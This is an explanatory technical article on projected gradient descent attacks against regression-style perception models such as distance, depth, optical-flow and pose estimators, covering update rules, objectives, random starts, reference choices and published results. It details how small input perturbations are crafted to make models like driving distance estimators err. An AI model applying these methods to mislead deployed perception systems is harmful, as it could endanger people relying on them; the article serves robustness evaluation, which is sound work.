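# Projected gradient descent attacks on regression-style perception models, and how their variants are compared

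## What does projected gradient descent do to an input?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) tests how badly a small change to an input can mislead a machine-learning model. It starts from an ordinary input, such as a camera image, and computes which direction of change would raise the model's error fastest. It then moves the image a short way in that direction. If the image has now changed by more than a fixed limit, PGD moves it back to the nearest point within that limit. After tens of these steps, the image often looks unchanged to a person, but the model's output can be badly wrong. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

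Most work on PGD concerns classifiers, which assign an image to one of a list of categories. Many perception models instead output a continuous quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead, the depth of every pixel, the motion between two video frames, or the position and orientation (the pose) of a camera. PGD also applies to these regression-style models because it requires only a number to increase, called the attack objective and written J below, and the slope of J with respect to each pixel. For a classifier, J is usually the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. For a distance estimator, J could be the squared error or the predicted distance itself.

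### What the attacker knows and may change

A robustness test begins with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reviews this practice before running PGD on two models that answer questions about images. PGD is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. White-box knowledge is a strong assumption about an outsider, but it suits an evaluation because a developer testing a model already has the weights and wants a result that does not depend on keeping them secret.

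The model must also be differentiable, at least nearly everywhere, so that backpropagation can compute the slope of the objective with respect to every pixel. Neural network training uses backpropagation to compute slopes with respect to the weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the error.

Call the original image x and the change δ. The attacker may choose any δ whose size does not exceed the perturbation budget ε, and size here depends on the norm:

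- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. Under an ℓ∞ budget every pixel may move up or down by as much as ε, whatever the others do, so the allowed set is a box around x.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ2 budget the attacker has one total to spend and can concentrate it on a few pixels or spread it over many. The allowed set is a ball.

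The same number describes perturbations of very different sizes in the two norms. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, a change of 0.1 to each of the 784 pixels has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8. The pixel scale also matters, because some papers use values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1. A budget of 8 on the first scale is about 0.031 on the second.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify a perturbation budget by the precision of the sensor. They argue that an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a model has no good reason to respond differently to smaller changes. Larger budgets rest on the looser idea that the altered image should still look like the original. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the ℓ∞ box as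 a stand-in for visual similarity and call better notions of similarity an important direction for research. They also point out that, with pixels on the 0 to 1 scale, a budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into uniform grey, which no model could interpret correctly.

### The maximisation problem and the update

The attacker wants the allowed change that makes the objective as large as possible:

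maximise J(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1 for every pixel.

The second condition keeps the result a valid image. For a neural network nobody can solve this problem by algebra, and J may have many separate peaks inside the allowed set. PGD approaches it step by step. In the standard ℓ∞ version, with xₜ for the image after t steps and α for the step size, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)) ).

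The gradient ∇J(xₜ) lists the slope of the objective with respect to each pixel. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, so every pixel with a nonzero slope moves up or down by α. The projection Π moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point in the set and leaves points already inside unchanged.

For an ℓ∞ budget, projection is simple arithmetic. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write it, for pixels from 0 to 255, as

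min{ 255, x + ε, max{ 0, x − ε, x′ } },

where x is the original pixel value and x′ the value after the step. Take a pixel that starts at 250 under a budget of 8. The budget alone would allow 242 to 258, and the valid range cuts that to 242 to 255. If a step carries the pixel to 257, clipping returns it to 255. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, note that this clipping is exactly the projection onto the overlap of the budget box and the range of valid pixels. The reason is that the overlap of two boxes is again a box, and the nearest point of a box can be found one coordinate at a time.

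Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection can no longer handle each pixel independently. If the perturbation δ is longer than ε, projection onto the ball multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂, which shortens it to length ε without changing its direction. Clipping the image to the valid pixel range afterwards keeps it within both limits, but the result is not always the nearest point that satisfies both.

The name "projected gradient descent" can mislead because the attack raises the loss J, while descent methods lower a function. Mądry and colleagues describe the method as PGD on the negative of the loss, which is equivalent to ascending J. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) say in a footnote to *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that their steps are gradient ascent but that they will keep the usual acronym. The ℓ∞ version uses only the signs of the gradient.

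### Why the sign step suits one norm and the normalised gradient the other

Using only the sign of each slope gives the best possible single step under an ℓ∞ limit, as long as the step is short enough for the objective to be approximately linear.

If g is the gradient of J at the current image and v is the step, a small step changes J by approximately g · v, the sum of gᵢvᵢ over all pixels i. When no pixel may move by more than α, the attacker can maximise each term separately because it depends on only one pixel. The maximum of gᵢvᵢ is α|gᵢ|, reached when vᵢ is α if gᵢ is positive and −α if gᵢ is negative. The best step is therefore v = α · sign(g), and the predicted gain is α‖g‖₁, which is α times the sum of the absolute values of gᵢ. A pixel with a small gᵢ still moves the full distance, because moving it doesn't limit how far any other pixel can move. If gᵢ is zero, every allowed vᵢ is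 equally good to first order, and the convention sign(0) = 0 leaves the pixel unchanged.

If the step v is instead limited to an ℓ2 length of α, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g · v ≤ ‖g‖₂‖v‖₂ ≤ α‖g‖₂, with equality throughout only when v points along g and has length α. The best step is therefore v = α · g/‖g‖₂, the normalised gradient scaled by α. Under this limit, moving one pixel further leaves less movement for the others, so the best step changes pixels with larger gradients more.

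In *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization*, Leplat, Mayorga and colleagues (2025) derive both results, for minimisation, from a single statement about norms. They observe that the step size acts as the radius of a trust region, the neighbourhood in which one relies on the linear approximation. Textbook steepest descent under ℓ∞ also multiplies the sign vector by ‖g‖₁, so the step shortens as the slopes flatten (*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, 2020). Standard PGD drops that factor and moves by α every time. Mądry and colleagues give the practical reason that signs make the step size easier to choose. A step of 0.01 changes a pixel by 0.01 whether its slope is 12 or 0.0012.

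A constructed example, small enough to check by hand, shows all of this at work. A model estimates the distance to an object, and an attacker may change two pixels, each by at most 0.1 in either direction. The predicted distance in metres is

d = 20 + 12δ₁ − 100δ₁² + δ₂,

and the attacker's goal is to increase it. Both pixels start far enough from black and white for the valid range to play no part. The slopes are 12 − 200δ₁ for the first pixel and 1 for the second. At the clean image the gradient is therefore (12, 1).

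With a step of 0.1, the sign rule moves to (0.1, 0.1), and the linear approximation predicts a gain of 0.1 × 13 = 1.30 m. A normalised-gradient step with an ℓ2 length of 0.1 moves to about (0.0997, 0.0083), leaving the second pixel almost unchanged, with a predicted gain of 1.20 m. This would be a mistake under the ℓ∞ budget, because the second pixel can add its 0.1 m without limiting how much the first can change.

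### From one step to many

The move to (0.1, 0.1) is the oldest attack in this family. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single sign step of the full budget, x + ε · sign(∇J(x)). It needs one gradient evaluation (one forward and one backward pass through the model).

They attribute the success of such a crude step to the number of pixels. If a model responds roughly linearly, and the average absolute slope is m across n pixels, a sign step of size ε shifts the response by εmn. That shift grows with n, while the largest change to any pixel stays at ε. Random noise of the same size shifts the response far less, because each pixel's change is as likely to lower the response as to raise it, so the changes cancel on average.

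FGSM is exact for a model whose output depends on a weighted sum of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues show this with a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after FGSM with a budget of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale.

A single step can fall short because of curvature. In the two-pixel example, the linear approximation predicted a gain of 1.30 m, but the true gain at (0.1, 0.1) is 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.1 = 0.30 m. The first pixel's contribution peaks at δ₁ = 0.06 and then falls. FGSM steps past this peak because it computes the slope only once, at the start.

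Kurakin and colleagues instead took many small steps, recomputing the gradient before each one and clipping after it, and called this the basic iterative method. Each run began at the clean image, and each step changed a pixel by 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget ε of 8. They chose this rule heuristically to let an image reach the edge of the box while keeping computation manageable. Across all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, FGSM halved the accuracy of an Inception v3 classifier even at the smallest budget they tried. The basic iterative method reduced accuracy further at budgets below 48. It also made finer changes, whereas FGSM at large budgets obscured the image with noise.

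Mądry and colleagues made this iterative attack the standard test, under the name PGD, and they usually start it from a random point inside the box. Their results show that a one-step test can be misleading. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using adversarial examples made by PGD with a budget of 8 out of 255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. When they instead trained networks on FGSM examples with large budgets, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD.

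More steps do not remove every difficulty, as the two-pixel example shows. Start at the clean image and use a fixed sign step of 0.04:

| Steps taken | δ₁ | δ₂ | Slope for δ₁ | Increase in predicted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 m |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.36 m |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −4 | 0.40 m |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.42 m |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −4 | 0.42 m |

The slope for the second pixel is always positive, so the pixel increases until the third step would take it to 0.12, and clipping holds it at 0.1 from then on. The first pixel alternates between 0.04, where the slope is positive and the attack adds 0.04, and 0.08, where the slope is negative and the attack subtracts 0.04. The run therefore keeps moving between (0.04, 0.1) and (0.08, 0.1), and the gain is 0.42 m at both points. The best possible gain is 0.46 m, at (0.06, 0.1), but each step skips over that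 point.

*The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) explains the behaviour in general terms. Moving a pixel by α · sign(gᵢ) is the same as moving it by its slope gᵢ multiplied by α/|gᵢ|. Near a peak the slope shrinks and the multiplier grows, so the pixel still moves the full distance when it should move less. In the example the multiplier is 0.04/12, or about 0.003, at the clean image and 0.01 on either side of the peak. Tao and colleagues note that this rule can fail to converge even on convex problems, the easiest kind in optimisation theory. The obvious fix is to shrink the step during the run.

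### Random starts and restarts

The result of a PGD run depends on its starting image because each step uses only the gradient at the current image. A run can therefore end near a local maximum of the loss even when there is a higher one elsewhere in the allowed set. A random start draws the first image uniformly from the box around x instead of using x itself. A restart is another run from a new random point, and the evaluator keeps the worst result across all runs.

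Gowal and colleagues give a simple example in which the starting point determines whether the attack succeeds. A linear classifier has three classes and a single input value, and the objective is valley-shaped over the allowed interval. A run that starts on the left climbs to the left end, where the classifier is wrong, while a run that starts on the right climbs to the right end, where the classifier is still correct. One random start succeeds half the time, and two succeed 75% of the time. They then drew a million random three-class linear classifiers. Even on these simple models, PGD with two restarts found a successful attack in only 96.16% of the cases where one existed.

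The objective in the two-pixel example has only one local maximum, but the starting point still affects the result. A run that starts at δ₁ = 0.01 ends up alternating between 0.05 and 0.09, with gains of 0.45 m and 0.37 m once the second pixel has reached its limit. The reported gain then depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, unless the attack stores the best iterate, which is the input with the highest objective value so far. Gowal and colleagues include this step in their general form of the algorithm, which compares each new point with the best one so far and keeps the best across restarts.

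In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) follows what is now ordinary practice, testing small classifiers of clothing images with 20 steps of size ε/4, a random start and three restarts, and keeping the worst outcome for each image. If every run goes to the end, this takes 60 gradient evaluations per image, compared with one for FGSM. More steps leave less computing time for restarts, and Gowal and colleagues found no clear rule for dividing the time between them. They advise tuning the attack with a single run first, then using the remaining time for restarts.

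The number of steps also has to match the step size. Mądry and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.01. Forty such steps can move a pixel by 0.4, which is enough to reach the edge of the box from the clean image. If a random start puts the pixel near one edge, though, the opposite edge is almost 0.6 away, which 100 steps can cover but 40 cannot.

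### Why the result is only a lower bound

Every image that PGD produces lies in the allowed set, so the worst-case error within the budget is at least as large as the error PGD finds. It may be larger, because PGD does not guarantee that the search has found the maximum. In the two-pixel example, an attack that reaches 0.42 m proves that the estimate can be pushed up by that much, but does not rule out 0.43 m. We can calculate the true maximum of 0.46 m only because the formula in that example is short enough to solve, and a real network has no such formula to check against.

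For classifiers, the same point is usually stated in terms of accuracy. The accuracy that remains under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) give this as the reason for publishing shared implementations of the attacks in the *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, since a good score may come from a robust model or from a poorly built attack.

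How loose is the bound in practice? Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, which they had trained against PGD, gives some idea. It classified 98.8% of clean images correctly, and its accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.3 fell as they spent more computation:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one run | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one run | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
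| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row. Testing it with FGSM alone would give an error rate of 4.4%, but the strongest of these attacks shows that the rate is at least 10.7%.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images. The runs ended at peaks in the loss that lay far apart but had very similar heights, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks than PGD, though they accepted that isolated higher ones might exist.

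Later results mostly fit that conjecture, though they lowered the measured accuracies. Mądry and colleagues had released their networks as a public challenge, and Gowal and colleagues reduced the digit classifier's accuracy to 88.21% just by tuning ordinary PGD. They reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 44.03%, from the earlier 45.8%, by using a different objective at each restart. Both drops were one or two percentage points, on networks that training against PGD had already made unusually resistant. The standard settings look less reliable in Gowal and colleagues' wider testing, where the usual combination of sign steps, cross-entropy loss and a fixed step size was never the best choice for any dataset or model they had tried in the previous year. All of this evidence comes from classifiers, so it does not settle how close PGD gets to the worst case when the output is a distance or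 a depth map.

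## What changes when the model outputs a quantity instead of a class?

A classifier changes its answer at a decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes are equally probable. An attack either moves the image across that boundary or fails to, so an evaluator can count the successes. A distance estimator has no such boundary, so the evaluator must decide how large an error matters before calling a change from 20 m to 20.3 m a success.

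In *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, Nguyen and Raff (2018) point out that a small change to the input should leave a classifier's answer the same, while a regression model's output must be expected to change a little. They could not see how to adapt the methods that prove a classifier robust, because those proofs rely on the prediction not changing at all.

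### Success needs a threshold or a score

One option is to choose an error threshold and count the attacks that exceed it. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, did this for three networks that predict a steering angle on a scale from −1 to 1. They counted an attack as successful if it shifted the prediction by more than 0.3, about three times the networks' typical error on clean images. They chose this threshold partly because a steering error of 0.3 adds up to a large displacement of the car. The success rates of all five attacks they tested began to fall once the threshold reached 0.3, so a stricter threshold would have given lower rates for the same runs.

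The threshold for a successful attack need not affect how the attack is computed. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) defines a successful attack on a regression network as one that moves the output by at least θ, and searches for one by minimising θ minus the size of the movement. Since θ is a constant, its gradient is zero, and changing its value does not change the steps.

The alternative is to report the error as a continuous score. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses the mean absolute error for agents with continuous actions because no discrete boundary separates their decisions. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, define a strong attack as one that finds the most destructive perturbation within a stated bound.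 (Optical flow is the apparent motion of each pixel between two video frames.) This is the maximisation problem that PGD already addresses, so in this respect regression suits PGD better than classification does. Any change in a regression model's output counts. In classification, however, a large change in the scores may leave the label as it was if the change points away from the boundary, as Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) note in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*.

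### Objectives for a continuous output

Cross-entropy needs class probabilities, which a distance estimator doesn't produce. Other classification attacks compare logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. The best known is the Carlini–Wagner attack, which raises the logit of a chosen class above all the others. Deng and colleagues left it out of their tests, reasoning that it relies on features of classifiers and so cannot work for regression.

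In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019) adapted the attack to models that estimate drowsiness and reaction time from brain signals. They kept its general form but replaced the gap between two logits with the gap between the model's output and a desired value.

Write f(x′) for the model's output at the perturbed input x′, and r for the reference output from which the evaluator measures error. The usual objectives for a single output are:

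- Squared error: J = (f(x′) − r)².
- Absolute error: J = |f(x′) − r|.
- Signed error: J = f(x′) − r to push the output up, or J = r − f(x′) to push it down.
- Distance to a target output τ: J = −|f(x′) − τ|, with a minus sign because PGD increases J and the attacker wants this distance to shrink.

An attack with a target output tests whether the model can be made to give a particular wrong answer, and does not push the output past it. Meng and colleagues' attack is similar because it minimises max{f(x) + t − f(x′), 0}, which reaches zero and has no gradient once the output has risen by t. Such an attack can show that an error of t is possible, but it does not search for the largest error.

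Adapting a two-term attack objective from classes to quantities needs care. Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, examined an attack designed for image segmentation. One term pushes the prediction away from the original answer, and the other pulls it towards a target. The two terms are compatible for class probabilities, because probability taken from one class must go to another. For depth, Wong and colleagues found that the first term keeps pushing the prediction away from the original answer even after it has reached the target.

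A short calculation shows how badly this can go. Suppose the clean prediction is 20 m, the target is 22 m, and the objective is the squared distance from the first minus the squared distance from the second. Then

(f − 20)² − (f − 22)² = 4f − 84,

which increases with f for ever. The target has dropped out, and the attack simply makes the predicted distance as large as it can. Wong and colleagues instead minimised only the distance to the target, which consistently brought the predictions closer to it.

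### Why squared and absolute error give the same step

By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared error is 2(f − r)∇f, where ∇f is the gradient of the output, and the gradient of the absolute error is sign(f − r)∇f. When the error is not zero, the squared-error gradient is the absolute-error gradient multiplied by 2|f − r|. This factor is positive, so it doesn't change the sign of any entry, and both objectives move every pixel in the same direction.

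In the two-pixel example of the previous section, where the clean prediction is 20 m, suppose the reference is 19 m. The error at the clean image is then 1 m, and ∇f is (12, 1). The squared-error gradient is (24, 2) and the absolute-error gradient is (12, 1), so the sign step is (α, α) for both. The normalised-gradient step used with an ℓ2 budget is also the same for both, because dividing each gradient by its length removes the factor of 2 between them.

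The same argument applies to any objective that increases smoothly with the size of the error. The attack in *A Novel Bifurcation Method* can use squared error, absolute error or the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. On a model with one output, all three produce the same attack when run from the same start with plain sign steps. They can produce different attacks when updates combine gradients from several steps, because the factor 2|f − r| changes during the run and weights some past gradients more than others.

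With several outputs, squared and absolute error are no longer equivalent even for a single sign step, because squared error gives more weight to outputs with larger errors. For example, one pixel might affect two outputs, the first with an error of 2 and a slope of 1 with respect to the pixel, and the second with an error of 0.5 and a slope of −3. The sum of squared errors then has a slope of 2(2 × 1 − 0.5 × 3) = 1, so the pixel moves up, while the sum of absolute errors has a slope of 1 − 3 = −2, which moves it down.

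The choice of loss matters for models that output a vector or a whole map. Schmalfuss and colleagues compare three candidates for optical flow. The average end-point error is the standard score, but its derivative is undefined wherever the predicted vector and the reference coincide. The mean squared error avoids that problem but is more sensitive to outliers. Cosine similarity, which earlier attacks on optical flow had used, measures only the angle between two vectors, so it is undefined if either is zero.

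*Left-right Discrepancy for Adversarial Attack on Stereo Networks* (2024) compares attack losses on stereo networks, which estimate depth from the shift, or disparity, between a left and a right image. Under iterative attack, adding a warping loss to the usual disparity loss produced much larger errors on AANet and CREStereo. On DeepPruner, the two objectives did about equally well, perhaps because that network was so vulnerable that either could cause large errors.

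### The attack that never starts

Evaluators often use the model's own clean prediction as the reference r, which requires no labels. At the clean image, f(x) − r is then zero, so the squared-error gradient 2(f − r)∇f is also zero, however large ∇f is. An attack that starts there never changes the image, so even after a thousand steps the error is exactly 0 m, which looks like perfect robustness.

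Absolute error does not help, because its derivative does not exist at zero error and common software libraries return a derivative of zero there.

Balda and colleagues extended attacks from classification to regression. For a task such as adding colour to a grey image, the correct answer is unknown, so they used the model's prediction instead. They observed that this makes the gradient zero at the input and the usual linear approximation useless, so they started from a random point nearby. PGD with a random start already does this, unlike the basic iterative method.

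Some published attacks start at the clean image and still work because their objectives have a nonzero gradient there. *Stereopagnosia* (Wong, Mundhra and Soatto, 2020) attacks stereo networks from a zero perturbation but measures the error from ground truth, so the gradient vanishes only if the network is exactly right. Meng and colleagues measure from the clean prediction, but their objective equals t at the clean input and its gradient comes directly from ∇f, so the first step proceeds normally.

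Another workaround is to approximate the model's output instead of the objective. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the outputs by Aδ, where A is the Jacobian, the table of each output's slope with respect to each pixel. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) and Balda and colleagues both seek the δ that makes Aδ longest. The squared length is flat at δ = 0 but rises in the directions that affect the output, so the search does not get stuck at the start.

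For a single output, A is the gradient of f. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the approximation has two equally good solutions, +ε · sign(∇f) and −ε · sign(∇f), which are the FGSM steps that increase and decrease the output. With many outputs, the method becomes impractical. The ℓ∞ problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and the Jacobian of a model that reproduces colour images of 680 by 480 pixels has nearly a trillion entries. PGD never stores the Jacobian, because backpropagation directly computes the gradient of the objective, which is a single number.

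### Overestimates and underestimates

Even a tiny random start will get a squared-error attack moving, since the sign step ignores the size of the gradient. The attack then pushes the output further from the reference on whichever side it started, above or below. Switching sides later would mean passing through zero error when the attack is trying to increase the error, so only an unusually large step is likely to carry the output across.

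The direction of the attack matters because the largest possible overestimate and underestimate can differ greatly. In the two-pixel example, d = 20 + 12δ₁ − 100δ₁² + δ₂, an attack can raise the estimate by at most 0.46 m above the clean prediction. It can lower the estimate by as much as 2.3 m, at the corner (−0.1, −0.1) of the allowed box, where the change is −1.2 − 1.0 − 0.1 = −2.3 m. The squared term lowers the estimate whichever way the first pixel moves, so it reduces overestimates and increases underestimates.

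About half of the allowed box gives an output above 20 m, so a single random start has about an even chance of missing an error five times larger than the one it finds. The following runs all use a reference of 20 m and a fixed sign step of 0.04:

| Objective | Start | Result | Largest error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Clean image | Never moves | 0 m |
| Squared error | Random, output above 20 m | Output rises | At most 0.46 m |
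| Squared error | Random, output below 20 m | Reaches (−0.1, −0.1) | 2.30 m |
| Signed error, upwards | Clean image | Alternates around the peak | 0.42 m |
| Signed error, downwards | Clean image | Reaches (−0.1, −0.1) | 2.30 m |

The downward run takes three steps, with changes of −0.68 m, −1.68 m and −2.30 m. It needs no random start because the gradient of a signed objective is ∇f or −∇f, neither of which depends on the error. Running both signed objectives and keeping the larger error avoids pushing the error only in the wrong direction, but takes twice as many gradient evaluations as one run. Two random restarts of the squared-error attack take the same number of evaluations and would still miss the underestimate about a quarter of the time. Each signed run can still end at a local peak, so random restarts remain useful in each direction.

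Reporting the two results separately is also useful in practice, because squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, even though their consequences can differ. A driving system that overestimates the distance to the car ahead may brake too late, while one that underestimates it may brake unnecessarily.

For a linear model, the attacker does not need to choose separately whether to raise or lower the output, provided the attack measures error against the ground truth. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) writes the worst-case squared error of such a model as a maximum over shifts of the output in both directions. If e is the error on the clean input and w is the vector of weights, an ℓ2 budget of ε lets the attacker shift the output by up to ε‖w‖₂ either way. The largest squared error is (|e| + ε‖w‖₂)², which the attacker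 reaches by pushing the output further in the direction in which it was already wrong. A squared-error attack that starts from the clean input also pushes the output in that direction.

Curvature breaks this rule. Suppose the true distance in the two-pixel example is 19.5 m, so the clean prediction of 20 m is half a metre too high. Squared-error PGD from the clean image pushes the estimate up, so its error cannot exceed 20.46 − 19.5 = 0.96 m. Pushing the estimate down to 17.7 m would give an error of 1.8 m.

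### Ground truth or the clean prediction?

Schmalfuss and colleagues give two reasons for measuring robustness against the model's prediction on the unperturbed video frames instead of against ground truth. First, comparing with ground truth measures accuracy, which they want to keep separate from robustness because improving one probably worsens the other. Second, perturbing the frames also changes the correct answer, and nobody knows the new answer when the perturbation covers the whole image.

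The second reason is strong for optical flow, which is defined as the motion that appears in the images. It is weaker for a distance estimator, because altering the pixels of a photograph does not change the true distance to the car. Nguyen and Raff also assume that the true values in their data stay the same, but admit that this is not strictly correct.

Measuring deviation from the clean prediction rewards a model for being unresponsive. A network that outputs 20 m for every image will show no deviation under any attack. Nguyen and Raff also note that a constant output leaves the attacker nothing to change but is useless. Deviation from the clean prediction therefore means little unless clean accuracy is reported with it.

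The error, measured from the true value, and the deviation, measured from the model's clean prediction, differ by at most the clean error, which is the error the model made before the attack. Suppose the true distance is 19.5 m and the model's clean prediction is 20.0 m. An attack that lowers the estimate to 17.7 m causes an error of 1.8 m and a deviation of 2.3 m, and the difference is the clean error of 0.5 m. For an accurate model, the choice of reference hardly changes the final score, but it can still determine whether a squared-error attack starts at all and whether it raises or lowers the estimate.

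Running both signed objectives makes the choice of reference less important. Neither gradient depends on the reference r, so the perturbations are the same for every reference. In the two-pixel example, the output can range from 17.7 m to 20.46 m. The worst error from any reference is its distance to the farther end of the range, so an evaluator who has found both ends can report the worst error from ground truth and the worst deviation from the clean prediction without running another attack.

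### Outputs with different units

A pose model may output a position in metres and an orientation in radians. Adding their squared errors gives a number with no physical meaning, and the attack then depends on the choice of units.

Suppose the position error is 0.2 m and the angle error is 0.1 radians. Raising one pixel increases the position error at a rate of 0.5 m, and reduces the angle error at a rate of 2 radians, per unit of pixel value. The slope of the summed squared error is 2(0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2) = −0.2, so the attack lowers the pixel to increase the error. If position is measured in centimetres instead, with the same model and image, the position error becomes 20 and its slope becomes 50. The slope of the sum is then 2(20 × 50 − 0.1 × 2) = 1,999.6, so the attack raises the pixel.

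The remedy is to divide each error by a scale in the same unit before adding, for example 0.1 m for position and 0.02 radians for angle:

J = ((p − p₀)/0.1)² + ((θ − θ₀)/0.02)²,

where p and θ are the predicted position and angle and p₀ and θ₀ their reference values. The scales might be the errors that the application can tolerate or the model's typical clean errors. They decide how much one kind of error counts against another, so an evaluator has to state them.

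For depth, Wong, Cicek and Soatto divide the error by the target depth to get a unitless result. An error of 1 m is then 20% at 5 m and 2% at 50 m. This works less well for angles, because zero is an ordinary orientation and the error can't be divided by it.

Attacking each output separately avoids the weighting. Nguyen and Raff did this with a ship-engine dataset, treating its two target quantities as separate regression problems. But separate attacks do not show how large both errors can be at once. Pushing the outputs up or down in every combination would cover that case, but a pose with three coordinates and three angles has 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and a depth map has far too many to try.

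### What Nguyen and Raff found in 2018

Nguyen and Raff studied attacks on regression because they had found few earlier studies, most of them on special cases such as linear models. They adapted FGSM and PGD with few changes, replacing the classification loss with the squared error between the prediction and the true value. PGD started from the unperturbed input and took ten steps of 0.025 within an ℓ∞ bound of 0.1, while FGSM took one step of 0.1.

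The inputs were tables of numbers instead of images, and the networks were small, with a single hidden layer. Nguyen and Raff trained each network six times from different random initial weights. The mean squared errors of the undefended networks were as follows (each row has its own unit, so only figures within a row are comparable):

| Quantity predicted | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
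| Boston house price | 14.7 | 48.3 | 48.9 |
| Murders in a community | 1,840 | 2,010 | 2,010 |
| Position of a CT slice in the body | 94.1 | 516 | 522 |
| Malware risk score | 0.067 | 0.278 | 0.322 |
| Wear of a ship's compressor | 0.00034 | 0.0172 | 0.0173 |
| Wear of a ship's turbine | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.0132 |

The attacks raised the error by about 9% on the murder data and by a factor of more than 90 on the turbine data. PGD added little to FGSM, at most slightly over 1% in every row except malware, where it added 16%. PGD probably added so little because these networks are nearly linear over such a small box, and a single sign step is optimal for a linear model. The result is therefore weak evidence about deep networks that take images as input.

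Their PGD also started from the unperturbed input and increased squared error, so it pushed each prediction further in the direction in which it was already wrong. For a nearly linear network, this direction probably produces the larger error, but they report no runs in the other one.

PGD did worse than FGSM in one case, on malware networks trained with a penalty on large gradients, where the error was 0.169 under FGSM and 0.157 under PGD. Both attacks searched the same box of allowed perturbations, so the higher figure is the better lower bound on the worst-case error, and PGD must have missed perturbations that FGSM found in a single step. PGD might have matched FGSM if it had stored the best iterate and used random starts.

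Nguyen and Raff interpreted adversarial examples in regression as a symptom of numerical instability, meaning that the network's output changes too much for a small change in input. Their defence penalised such changes during training, but only those larger than the difference in true value between a training example and its nearest neighbour. It gave the lowest error under PGD on five of the six problems, and on the house prices it reduced that error from 48.9 to 25.0.

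Later work has not settled on one definition of a regression attack. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) follows Nguyen and Raff's view of instability and says that formal definitions are still lacking, although other researchers had already proposed threshold-based ones. Its experiments extend the approach to images, including photographs of faces. The FGSM budget is 1/255 for images and 0.1 for other data, but the budget for five-step PGD is 0.3, so the difference between the FGSM and PGD errors does not measure the benefit of more steps.

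## How do step-size schedules work, and how much do they help?

A fixed step size is a compromise, because steps must be large enough early in a run to move each pixel across the allowed set but small enough later to settle on a maximum.

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, a pixel needs a step size α of at least 2ε/T to move from one edge of the box to the other in T steps. In the two-pixel example, where d = 20 + 12δ₁ − 100δ₁² + δ₂ and each pixel may change by up to 0.1, ten steps of 0.005 from the clean image end at (0.05, 0.05). At that point δ₁ is close to its best value of 0.06, but δ₂ is only halfway to its limit. The attack increases d by 0.40 m, out of a possible 0.46 m.

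Steps that are too large repeatedly overshoot the maximum, which is why the gain never exceeded 0.42 m with a fixed step of 0.04. If the attacker halves the step to 0.02 once the first pixel is alternating between 0.04 and 0.08, the next step moves that pixel to 0.06, where the slope is zero, and the gain rises to 0.46 m.

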